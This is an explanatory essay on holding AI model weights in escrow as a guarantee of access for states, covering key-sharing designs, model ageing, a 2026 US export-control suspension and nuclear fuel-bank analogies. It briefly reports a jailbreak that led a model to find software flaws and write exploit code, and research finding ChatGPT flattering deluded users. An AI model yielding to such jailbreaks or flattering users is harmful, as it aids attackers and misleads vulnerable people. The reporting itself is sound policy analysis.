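# How escrowed AI models fall behind the frontier, and what that does to guarantees of access

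## What an escrowed model is, and why it ages

An escrowed AI model is a stored copy of a trained model that a third party, or several parties together, hold for a named beneficiary and release only on agreed conditions. They store the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware and software can run the model without asking its developer.

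Model escrow comes up mostly in discussions of international agreements on AI. Some researchers have proposed agreements that would limit who builds frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time. A state that accepts such a limit depends on those who still build these models, and it will want some assurance that it won't lose access. A copy in escrow could provide some, but the copy stays as it was on the day of deposit while developers release new leading models every few months. Hardly anyone has written about this problem directly, so the arguments have to rely on analogy and on related work about benefit sharing, chip controls and hardware guarantees.

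### The bargain

Much of this thinking starts from nuclear arms control. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and keep a right to civilian nuclear technology. O'Keefe (2024) applies this pattern to AI in *Chips for Peace*. Member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and coordinate, chiefly through export controls on chips and cloud computing, to keep non-members from undercutting the first two commitments. The shared benefits would compensate states for the burdens of regulation and nonproliferation. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software.

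Under O'Keefe's proposal, members regulate frontier AI but do not have to renounce it. A stricter agreement would ask some members to build none at all. What those states receive in return would then matter much more, because they could not fall back on programmes they had given up. Such a state is referred to here as the beneficiary state. The supplier is both the developer that provides the model and the government that can permit or forbid it to do so, and the two may want different things.

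In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a summary of a longer report from the research organisation GovAI, Clare, Manning and Dennis list reasons a leading state might offer access. It could make access conditional on common safety standards, or try to calm a race by making it seem less harmful to lose. They also note that some forms of sharing create dependencies that frontier states can use to influence the recipients, which a frontier state with geopolitical aims may count as an advantage. So the supplier's government may not want to give an irrevocable assurance, since the power to revoke access is part of what it gains from sharing.

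While the beneficiary fears losing its supply, O'Keefe worries that badly designed sharing could let a recipient break the agreement and keep what it had received, including computing power and model weights.

### Forms of access

The simplest thing to offer is a hosted service, where the model runs on the developer's own servers and users abroad send it requests. Clare and colleagues suggest widening this live access through subsidies, regional pricing or export financing. O'Keefe adds dedicated inference capacity, which is computing power set aside to run models for a particular state. Live access does not age, because the developer can swap in each new model as it comes, but the developer can also change or withdraw access within hours.

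Computing power is the second thing on offer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sketches four institutions, with access to advanced AI chips as the main inducement to join any of them. One, a "Secure Chips Agreement", would bar chip exports to states without certified regulation. Chips already in a beneficiary's data centre are hard to take back, but they come without a model, and the next shipment is always in doubt. *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (VOA, 2026) describes a November declaration in which the United States, Singapore and eight others agreed to protect AI supply chains, but mentions no promise to give any signatory access to a model. Within days, according to *New AI Export Controls* (Dechert, 2026), a US rule of 19 November extended licence requirements for advanced computing items to five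 more countries, including Singapore. The rule also tightened controls on remote use of large data centres by companies headquartered in China.

Belfield describes two ways the United States and its allies could share a frontier model they trained jointly. The project could run the model centrally and let users in every member country reach it over the internet. Or it could transfer the weights securely to licensed companies or agencies in each country, which would adapt the model and serve it locally. He compares the second option to a central enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations while an international agency watches for diversion. For AI, inspectors would watch for copying and for retraining that gave the model dangerous abilities.

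The uranium comparison works well for custody but poorly for aging. A fuel rod gives the same heat even if the enrichment plant has since improved, whereas a model's worth depends heavily on what other people's models can do.

### The suspension of June 2026

Until the summer of 2026, the fear of a cut-off was largely hypothetical, though some middle powers were already uneasy. In May, ORF Middle East pointed out that foreign institutions could not force a private American company to give them the access their regulators thought their financial systems needed.

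On 9 June the US developer Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had heavy safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for letting trusted organisations find and fix flaws in important software. Three days later, an export control directive from the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

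The government cited national security. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specifics. The company understood the trigger to be a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, and did not think a narrow one justified recalling a model already in wide commercial use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later gave a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tested weaker models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. According to *AI Company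 Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the directive was the first known US use of export control authority of this kind.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. (This is Anthropic's date; the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* gives 30 June.) On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July, nineteen days after the order, Fable 5 returned to users worldwide. Foreign partners in Glasswing still had no date for regaining access, and Anthropic was coordinating with the government about them.

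Fable 5 returned with a new classifier trained by Anthropic, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks suspect ones. By Anthropic's own figures, it stopped the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also caused more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 handles it instead. Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to future models and their safeguards before release.

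According to Anthropic's statements, its older models stayed available throughout. On 12 June it wrote that "access to all other Anthropic models will not be affected", and on 30 June it named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as suspended. The order therefore cut off the newest models and left their predecessors running, which matters a good deal for deciding which model a promise of access should have covered. The order was also mild, since a government that wanted to put pressure on a particular state could have cut off the older models too.

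Andersson Lipcsey (2026) writes that Anthropic gave NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos 5 on 2 June, and that they lost it ten days later. The chronology is somewhat unclear, since Anthropic dates the release of Mythos 5 to 9 June, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says Anthropic offered the EU access in early June after weeks of negotiation. According to *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an Axios report reprinted by Ya Libnan, on 1 July European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier was still looking forward to talks on gaining access, and said the EU had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. The same report says that a United Arab Emirates official wanted trusted partners to help set the controls, and that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access.

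More than 100 American and allied cyber experts signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions, though the German Marshall Fund also found that trust between American and European cyber defenders had held up well. The G7 leaders met the heads of the AI companies at Evian during the suspension. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, they did not discuss the directive and settled nothing. RUSI expected the cut-off to strengthen the push for home-grown models, and noted that a group of British firms had just announced plans for a "fully sovereign" one.

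In October, the White House reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced US models, according to Butcher (2026), who was relaying The Telegraph in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. Two days after that report, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published its framework for AI models, and that outsiders could not tell whether it rules out sharing the models with foreign governments.

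### How escrow would work

Escrow is meant to address both fears from the original bargain. The beneficiary state gets something the supplier cannot switch off remotely, and the supplier does not hand over working weights unless something has gone wrong.

In a simple version, the developer saves one fixed copy of its model's weights, a checkpoint, and encrypts it. This encrypted checkpoint, the deposit, can sit in a neutral country or even in the beneficiary's own data centre, since it is useless without the key. The parties use threshold secret sharing, a standard technique, to split the key among *n* holders so that any *k* of them can rebuild it together and fewer than *k* learn nothing about it. The holders might be the supplier's government, the beneficiary, an international body and a couple of neutral states. They release their shares when an agreed condition is met, typically that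 the beneficiary has lost its live access.

If *k* of *n* holders must agree to a release, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block it by refusing. With five holders, blocking takes three refusals if the threshold is three, but only two if it is four. At a threshold of four, a supplier's government with one close ally among the holders could therefore block any release. A low threshold protects the beneficiary but exposes the supplier to a premature release.

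The release condition is just as easy to get wrong. A condition that read "the beneficiary loses access while domestic users keep it" would not have been met from 12 to 26 June 2026, because Anthropic had switched the models off for Americans as well. It would have been met for Mythos 5 only once the US organisations got it back.

No working escrow of frontier weights between states appears to exist as of December 2026. There are only proposals, and the nearest ones differ from escrow in important ways. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers add-ons to AI chips that would enforce rules about their use. A state could use them to share its model irrevocably on other states' devices. The recipients could use the model in private but could not extract the weights or remove the safeguards. This is stronger than escrow because the recipients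 have a running model from the first day. The paper also acknowledges that such a guarantee could become insufficient if AI progress leaves the states too far apart, which is the ageing problem.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses the word escrow for a deposit of money or AI chips that the United States would put beyond its own control to make a promise of restraint believable. Two of the difficulties it raises also apply to escrowed model weights: a state with powerful AI might steal the deposit back, and whoever controls the deposit might destroy it.

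Developers would probably resist. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that they withhold even superseded models partly because they fear distillation, in which a rival trains a smaller model to replicate a better one's behaviour. An encrypted deposit is less exposed than a public download, but only until someone decrypts it.

*Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on how states can prepare for losing access to foreign models, calls possession of weights "necessary but not sufficient". It gives the example of Kimi K3, a model with public weights, which its Chinese developer Moonshot recommends running on clusters of sixty-four or more AI chips. A beneficiary without such a cluster could receive a model like this from escrow and be unable to run it.

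### How a fixed copy ages

A checkpoint opened after three years gives the same answers it gave on the day of deposit, but it is less useful because everything around it has changed. Staleness here means this loss of usefulness. It grows with the time since the model was at the frontier, and it has several causes, which may progress at different rates.

The most familiar way an escrowed model ages is in capability, as newer models do things it cannot. How quickly that gap opens depends on how capability is measured. For some purposes, what matters is how far the escrowed model trails the newest ones. Anthropic claimed in June that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model, and a state defending its networks against an attacker with Mythos 5 would find little reassurance in a much older model. For other purposes, the escrowed model only has to be good enough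 for the task, and it remains so as newer models appear.

Version drift is a separate problem. Users write prompts for the particular model they have, connect software to it and learn where it fails. If the live service changes and the deposit does not, the released model will behave differently from the one their systems were built for. This can happen without new weights. Fable 5 kept its name through the suspension, but by 1 July it was refusing routine coding requests that it would have answered on 9 June, because the classifier around it had changed. A deposit made on launch day would have differed from the live service three weeks later. What users call "the model" is usually a set of weights plus the systems around them, so an escrow agreement that covers only the weights omits part of it.

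An escrowed model's training data also ends at a fixed date, so the model lacks information about later laws, prices or software releases unless someone supplies it. Users can fill much of this gap by connecting the model to a search engine or to their own documents, and this is probably the easiest kind of ageing to fix. The gap matters more when a task is about the missing information itself, such as security flaws that researchers disclosed last month.

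Safeguards age too, which should worry the supplier at least as much as the beneficiary. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof, so a developer has to keep finding new jailbreaks and patching them. In June, Anthropic took about two weeks to train the new classifier. An escrowed copy gets no patches. A jailbreak found in the live model may well work on the deposit, since the two can share the same weights, and the developer's fix would protect only its own servers. The supplier could add updated classifiers to the deposit without changing the weights, but after release the beneficiary decides whether to run them, unless the hardware enforces their use.

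The cost of running the model is the least discussed of these. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computation, and Clare and colleagues observe that the price of using advanced models has been falling rapidly. The deposit keeps the size and design it had when the developer saved it. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A two-year-old deposit then needs four times the computation of an equally capable new model, and a three-year-old one needs eight times. Better chips do not close this gap, because the new model runs on them too. For a state with limited hardware, the extra computation reduces the number of people and offices that can use the deposit at once.

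## The case that an old model is still worth guaranteeing

Although an escrowed model falls behind as newer ones appear, it keeps the abilities it had on the day of deposit. If it could translate a court judgment or find a bug in a payroll program then, it can still do so three years later. The case for guaranteeing an old model starts from this fact, and parts of the case also appear in debates about AI exports, software maintenance and nuclear fuel.

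### A floor under a cut-off

How much a state loses in a cut-off depends on what it can fall back on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government has 100 kinds of work that AI might do. Its live model handles 90 of them well, and an older model in escrow handles 60. If live access ends, the government loses help with all 90, or with only 30 if the key holders release the older model. That model will still handle 60 however good the live model becomes, so it sets a minimum for the help the state can fall back on.

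Guaranteed access to the old model also weakens threats. A supplier's government that wants something from the beneficiary can threaten to take away only 30 kinds of help instead of 90. This effect doesn't require anyone to open the escrow, so for some states it may matter more than the model itself.

A fallback is useful if it beats whatever else the state could get, even if it is worse than what the state lost. If the deposit handles 60 kinds of work and another supplier, or an open-weight model that anyone may download, handles 50, the deposit adds 10. Once that alternative handles 70, the deposit adds nothing. If *D* is what the deposit can handle and *A* is what the best alternative can handle, the deposit is worth max(0, *D* − *A*). This assumes that the better model can do everything the weaker one can, which isn't always true. The deposit's abilities don't decline, but guaranteeing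 access to it is valuable only while *A* stays below *D*.

The June 2026 suspension suggests another limit to the value of escrowing old models. Anthropic's older models kept running, so its customers could still use them without any escrow. In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Both restrictions fell on the newest models, so a two-year-old deposit would have helped almost nobody. It would matter in a harsher cut-off that also took away the older models.

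### The "good enough" view

Whether a state would settle for 60 kinds of help out of 90 depends on what it wants from AI. Most people who argue that countries don't need the best model are writing about exports and worry that the United States is losing customers to China.

In *Global AI Leadership Requires More than the Best Models* (The Cipher Brief, August 2025), a former White House and State Department official who promoted American technology abroad writes that, in their experience, most countries want AI that meets basic needs, fits the systems they already have and comes as a simple package. The Chinese developer DeepSeek could supply that to countries that already use Chinese networks, and they would not have to buy the costlier infrastructure that advanced American models need. This is one practitioner's observation, offered without data.

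Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded in 140 markets in the weeks after its release, and had passed 125 million downloads by July 2025. These figures show that people will readily try a cheap model that trails the frontier. But downloads of a free phone app are weak evidence of what a government would accept in return for giving up its own programme.

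*From Architecture to Execution* (Kennedy and Kucik, 2026), which reports on a New York University roundtable with participants from industry, finance and government, gives reasons that bear more directly on governments. Kennedy and Kucik write that AI in many emerging economies is held back by shortages of reliable energy, capital, trained staff and regulators, not by the sophistication of the model. AI also competes for money with power grids and internet connections. They expect mid-tier and open-weight models to determine who adopts what, because such models cost less and people can adapt them to local languages and rules. They also warn that sudden policy shifts can wreck infrastructure plans that take years, which is a reason to value a dependable model over a more capable one.

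The argument has two weaknesses when applied to escrow. First, the countries that Kennedy and Kucik describe are mostly not the ones that an agreement would pay to stay out of frontier AI. A state worth paying could plausibly build a frontier model, and it probably has the engineers, industries and armed forces to use one, so its standard for "good enough" is likely to be higher. Second, even an old frontier checkpoint is expensive and difficult to run. The "good enough" view is therefore a reason to deposit a smaller model as well, one that a beneficiary with modest hardware could use on the day of release.

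Advocates of sovereign AI want states to control the AI they use. After the June suspension, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it*, called for options to run American models locally, so that other countries could build on them without being exposed to abrupt policy shifts in Washington. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a report from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies. They conclude that almost no country can control every layer of AI, from minerals to applications, and recommend that governments spread their dependence over several suppliers. They also warn that domestic systems may perform worse than foreign ones and leave governments with stranded investments. A state that kept a foreign model in local custody could avoid some of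 that expense, since it would not have to train the model.

### Continuity

An old model is useful even when nobody has cut off a state's access. Users fit their prompts and software to a particular model, so they lose some of that work when the developer replaces it, even with a better one. A fixed copy keeps behaving as it did in testing.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, measured the effect early. They put the same questions to the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models behind ChatGPT at the time, on eight tasks. They left OpenAI's default instructions in place and chose a low setting for randomness, so that the answers would vary less. GPT-4's results on six measures were:

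| GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Says correctly whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Writes code that runs as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Same code, with non-code text removed | 52% | 70% |
| Answers opinion-poll questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Exact answers to multi-step questions, through the LangChain software | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Correct answers on a US medical licensing exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |

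The code results are the best evidence for keeping a fixed copy. By June GPT-4 was solving more of the 50 programming problems, but it had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks, so the code failed when the team sent it straight to an automatic checker. The update would have broken software that a business had built around the March version, even though the newer model was better. But in the LangChain test, the update repaired a system that had hardly worked, because in March GPT-4 often ignored the answer format that the software expected.

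Much of GPT-4's fall on prime numbers reflects a change in behavior, and doesn't show that it got worse at arithmetic. The test had 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, and in June GPT-4 called nearly all of them composite, which scores about 50% regardless of a model's arithmetic ability. It had also stopped working through the problem step by step when asked to, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to about 4. The change would still be a problem for someone whose software relied on the old behavior.

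Some of this variation is noise, since a model can answer the same question differently when asked twice. Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion questions. Answers differed between the two runs 2.8% of the time for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, while 27% of the opinions changed between March and June. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this the closest published counterpart to a proper test of how much drift is only noise, and notes that the behavioural studies of deployed models he reviewed do not state how small a change they could detect.

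A more serious caveat is that Chen and colleagues compared two versions that OpenAI openly offered under different dates, so a customer could stay on the March version for as long as OpenAI kept it available. The study therefore measured how an announced update affects users. Later work looked for changes to models whose names stayed the same.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT. Graders scored each reply for harmful behaviour, such as flattery, and helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. When the team tested the same ChatGPT-5 endpoint (the address through which software reaches a model) two months later, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. The two human graders agreed only moderately with each other. The endpoint's name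 also ended in "latest", so customers could expect changes, but they couldn't know from the name when the changes would come or what they would be.

The broadest evidence comes from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). Every hour for more than four months, the team sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints run by ten companies and recorded the probabilities each model gave to its possible next words. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, but a lasting shift means something about the service has changed. The team flagged 37 suspected changes, a little under one per endpoint per year, and 34 of them affected open-weight models, whose users might have expected stability because the weights are public. When the team asked some of the companies to confirm changes, two replied that they could not share details.

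Researchers found no change at any of OpenAI's 19 endpoints. This weakens the continuity argument, since a careful host can apparently keep a model unchanged without escrow. The host can still retire the model, or a government can order the host to switch it off.

Chauvin and colleagues' method also detects changes in hardware and serving software, and it doesn't distinguish these from changes to the weights. This matters for escrow because a released checkpoint would run in a different data centre, perhaps on different chips, and its answers could change somewhat even with the same weights. It would help if the supplier also deposited its serving software, along with test questions and the live model's answers to them.

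The beneficiary's own settings could change the model's behaviour further. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, some of it deliberately harmful, and tested it with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning on, its answers looked normal until 90% of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A state short of chips might well shorten its model's reasoning to save computing power, and would then be running the model in a way it had never tested. Kaplan damaged this model on purpose, so an ordinary escrowed model's behaviour might change much less.

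Users have also protested when developers retired a model they relied on. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI restored GPT-4o after complaints, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o and sorted them using a smaller OpenAI model. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28% complained that nothing equivalent had replaced it, 31% cited its style or the quality of its answers, and 37% cited trust or an emotional bond.

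Some GPT-4o users did not see a more capable model as a replacement. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), an analysis of 1,482 posts, quotes a creative professional who had used GPT-4o as a business partner, and another user who wrote "I don't care if your new model is smarter". People who post under a protest hashtag are hardly typical users, and a ministry is unlikely to become attached to a chatbot, but some of these people had built their work around the model.

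A fixed copy also has to be of the version users want. OpenAI kept changing GPT-4o while it was in service, and Wu notes that the company has never offered a fixed copy of the later version. The newest fixed copy dates from November 2024, so even a customer willing to keep paying could not get a fixed copy of the model that people were defending in 2026.

### The uranium reserve in Kazakhstan

The closest working example of a guaranteed fallback is the reserve that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps in Kazakhstan of low-enriched uranium, the basic ingredient of fuel for most nuclear power stations. According to the IAEA, it owns and controls the reserve, which holds 90 tonnes at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen. That is enough to run one large reactor of 1,000 megawatts, according to Enerdata's *IAEA and Kazakhstan agreed build low enriched uranium bank*. Donors including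 the United States, the European Union and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private foundation, gave $150 million, which NucNet reports should cover 20 years of operation.

A member state can ask for this uranium only as a last resort. The IAEA sets five conditions:

- exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to a nuclear power plant;
- the state cannot get the uranium from the market, from another state or in any other way;
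- the IAEA's latest safeguards report found that the state had not diverted declared nuclear material;
- the IAEA's Board of Governors is not considering any safeguards issue in that state;
- the state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement that will cover the uranium.

The Director General decides whether a request meets these conditions and keeps the Board informed. The state pays the full cost of restocking the reserve and may use the uranium only to make fuel for a power reactor.

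This arrangement gives the donors less control than most escrow designs would give a supplier. The donors gave money, and the IAEA owns what it bought. If the deposit were a model, the supplier's government would probably hold one of the keys and would still have a stake in what happened to the model.

The main difference between stored uranium and a stored model is how they age. Uranium-235, the isotope used as fuel, has a half-life of about 700 million years, and a reactor needs fuel of the same specification throughout its working life, so the stock needs replacing only after someone has used it. A stored model has no such fixed specification to meet, so it falls further behind whenever rival models improve. But the model is the better reserve in that using it doesn't deplete it. One checkpoint could serve several states for years, whereas a single large reactor would exhaust the uranium.

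The condition that a state have no other source would also work badly for models. One supplier's uranium is about as good as another's, so it makes sense to refuse a state that can buy elsewhere. An AI escrow with the same rule would refuse a state that had lost access to a frontier model if it could still get any other model, however weak. The escrow agreement would have to specify how good a substitute must be to count.

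No state had asked to draw on the IAEA's low-enriched uranium reserve since it opened in December 2019, according to the host plant in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. This may mean the market works and nobody has needed the reserve. But a guarantee can reassure people without ever being used, so the lack of requests is little evidence of whether the reserve reassures anyone.

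### Loss of service and loss of parity

Most people who doubt the value of an old escrowed model accept that it would still work. They object that a guaranteed minimum matters little if rivals keep improving. A state limited to that minimum while others move to better models falls further behind each year, leaving its firms to compete with better-equipped rivals and its armed forces to plan against them.

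Defenders of guaranteeing an old model can reply that losing a service and falling behind others are separate harms. If a benefits office relies on a model to read applications and the model disappears, claimants go unpaid that week. If the office keeps an old model while its counterpart abroad gets a better one, it works more slowly than the counterpart, but claimants still get their money. Governments seem to recognise the distinction. Tanner and colleagues list four reasons why states seek control over AI, and they list the security and continuity of critical systems separately from economic value and strategic dependence.

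The two harms also happen at different speeds. A state can lose a service in an afternoon, but it loses parity over months or years, which gives it time to look for another supplier. The old model keeps the state's systems running during the move. For this purpose, a copy of the version those systems were built on may work better than a more capable model that nobody has tested with them. If the state instead restarted its own frontier programme, the move would probably take years, and the state would depend on the old model for much longer.

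The case for guaranteeing an old model is much weaker where a service exists to resist an opponent. If an attacker's newer model finds flaws that a network defence team's model misses, the team is no longer on equal terms with the attacker and has, for practical purposes, lost the service. Even the Washington Examiner piece, which argued for local copies, warned that keeping America's best defensive tools from trusted governments would give adversaries more time to exploit weak networks.

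## The case that only near-frontier access reassures

A state can keep its services running on an old model and still lose ground to states with newer ones. Some writers think this loss of position is what governments should fear. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues this at length in essays addressed to middle powers, by which he means countries other than the United States and China that cannot build frontier AI alone. He writes about importing AI, not escrow, so applying his argument to a stored copy takes an extra step.

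### The argument

Leicht's *Import Imperatives*, an essay from early 2026, gives two reasons for wanting good AI. The first is that better AI helps a country's researchers, firms and public services whatever anyone else has. Leicht admits that this alone wouldn't justify paying for the best, just as no country pays everyone a top salary even though talented people outperform mediocre ones. The second reason, competition, is his case for wanting the frontier. Firms with inferior AI may lose to rivals with better systems. Governments may be overwhelmed by filings, legal challenges and synthetic media that other people produce with AI. Attackers will have nearly the best models, so a country that defends itself with weaker ones will be at a disadvantage.

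In May 2026 Leicht, in *Cut Off*, added that frontier access would soon be scarce. Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A state's firms, offices and security services have to hold their own against others who use AI.
2. Margins in these contests are thin, so even a small gap in the quality of models can decide them.
3. Nobody can stockpile AI capability, so a state needs a continuing supply.
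4. Falling prices make last year's capability cheap, while the frontier stays scarce and expensive.
5. Therefore only continuing access to models at or near the frontier can reassure a state.

If this is right, a stored copy reassures a state for a few months at most, until newer models leave it behind.

### How far thin margins reach

Leicht supports the claim about thin margins with two examples. High-frequency traders build enormous infrastructure to gain microseconds, and AI developers treat even slight leads in capability as decisive. He expects AI to spread this kind of competition through the whole economy. But in both examples whoever is first takes most of the gains, as when a trader who is a microsecond late misses the trade. A furniture maker with slightly worse software only has slightly higher costs.

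The size of the cost disadvantage depends on how much of a firm's work AI does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a competitor's newer model does office work for 10% less, and that office work is a fifth of the furniture maker's costs. The furniture maker is then about 2% more expensive overall. That is serious for an exporter with a 3% profit margin but hardly matters to a plumber, who doesn't compete with foreign firms. The disadvantage grows as AI takes over more of a firm's work, so this objection gets weaker every year if Leicht is right about the pace of change.

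His worry about government offices has a similar gap. An office that receives too many filings needs to process them cheaply, and an older model may read ten thousand routine planning objections perfectly well. The office needs a newer model when someone, such as a tax adviser searching for loopholes, is using one to outwit it. Governments, unlike firms, can also change the rules of these contests, for example by charging for filings or limiting their length.

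The argument is strongest for security, but even there the relevant comparison is with the attacker's model. Leicht expects attackers to get their models through theft, jailbreaks and open-source releases, which would leave many of them somewhat behind the frontier. A recent deposit might be enough against a criminal gang running an open-weight model, but it wouldn't be enough against a state that builds frontier models itself.

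Leicht says he doesn't expect every use to need the very best AI. He thinks the odds are decent that some will, and that a responsible government shouldn't forgo frontier access on those odds. This is a good reason to want frontier access, but it doesn't make a weaker fallback worthless, because a state could need the newest models for a tenth of its work and manage with an old one for the rest. The claim that only near-frontier access reassures also requires showing that a state that loses the contests decided by thin margins would lose the others too.

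Leicht's best attempt to make this case came in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast. The interviewer, Tom Reed, asked why it would be so bad for France or England if the United States had frontier AI first. Leicht said it was an open question in which fields the frontier matters that much. He conceded that discovering a new material a few months earlier makes little difference if it takes 24 months to get into production. But he expects production to speed up and each product to generate data for the next, so that the advantage of an early start compounds.

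A leader can stay a few months ahead without its percentage lead in quality growing, though. If products improve by half every year, a four-month lead makes the leader's product about 14% better, and ten years later it is still about 14% better. The lead compounds only if being ahead also makes the leader improve faster. Leicht thinks this happens in AI development, because developers use their best models to build the next ones and can refuse to let competitors do the same. A state that has agreed not to build frontier AI has already given up competing in this way, and no deposit, old or new, would change that.

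Reed also suggested that Europeans would get better products from American firms. Leicht agreed that this wouldn't be catastrophic in the near term but was more concerned about bargaining power, since the United States could cut Europe off with far less harm to itself than Europe could inflict in return. That is true however good the models Europe receives, so it is a better argument for owning a frontier model than for being supplied with one.

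Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, think middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. If adoption matters that much, a country with an older model built into every ministry might do better than one with the newest model and few officials who use it, but Leicht and Ball are writing about frontier models.

### Stockpiles and prices

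Leicht writes that "you can't stockpile AI capability" in a passage about exporters who restrict supply, as oil producers do. A model needs computing power each time it runs. A supplier that is short of chips, or claims to be, can ration its foreign customers, who have no stockpile of answers to use instead.

This is true of answers, but a state with a model's weights and enough chips can keep producing its own. For that state, an escrowed model is a stockpile of capability, though it doesn't preserve the state's position relative to people with newer models. So the stockpiling claim mostly repeats the argument about thin margins, except for a beneficiary without chips, which would remain as exposed to rationing as before.

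Leicht's point about prices weakens the case for escrow more. He says that Mythos-level ability may be very cheap next year, but a "Mythos 2" will not be cheaper than Mythos. This is his reply to people who take comfort in falling prices, and he adds that frontier capabilities have been getting more expensive for years.

He also points to a shortage of computing power. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had more users than it could serve and was leasing Colossus 1, a data centre with roughly 220,000 Nvidia chips that Elon Musk's company had built to train its own model, Grok. But the data centre was available to lease because Grok couldn't fill it, so part of the problem was how the chips were distributed among companies.

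For escrow, Leicht's point about cheap models matters more than the one about expensive models. If models with last year's capabilities are on sale everywhere, a deposit may add nothing. But a government order can cut off access to cheap American models as easily as expensive ones, so the deposit would be redundant only if a cheap model were available from outside the supplier's control.

Leicht expects new models to reach users in stages. American security agencies would get a model first, then trusted defenders, then companies that pass strict checks. Everyone else would get it a few months after development, often only through chatbots and similar products. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But Fable 5 had returned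 to users worldwide within three weeks, a much milder outcome than Leicht forecast.

If the forecast comes true, it weakens his case against a stored copy. Ordinary foreign customers would be using models that were already some months old, so the gap between a recent deposit and live access would be smaller than it is today.

### Contracts for live access

Leicht wants governments to sign long-term agreements with developers, instead of relying on a stored copy of a model. The agreements would cover both official use and the terms offered to private firms. To secure them, he mainly proposes trading compute for access. A country would host data centres for an American company, perhaps with subsidised energy, and the developer would promise in writing to keep supplying frontier models. A developer that broke its promise would lose the electricity supply to an expensive data centre. At a minimum,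 Leicht would ask that any model on general sale in the United States also go on sale in the host country.

Parity avoids the problem of ageing because it covers whatever is newest, so nobody has to replace a stored copy. But it is untested, and Leicht told 80,000 Hours that no existing deal includes it. The United Arab Emirates had little leverage to ask for more than permission to import the chips. The negotiations over OpenAI's Stargate Norway project took place before access was an acute worry.

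Britain has since tried a related bargain. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), published with the October budget, offers strategic data centres faster grid connections and ministerial support if they meet certain tests. BCLP's *The UK Government's Data Centre Covenant Explained* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the tests, which include "secure, resilient UK access to compute for critical services and national priorities". The tests mention computing power but not models, which a deposit could supply in a cut-off.

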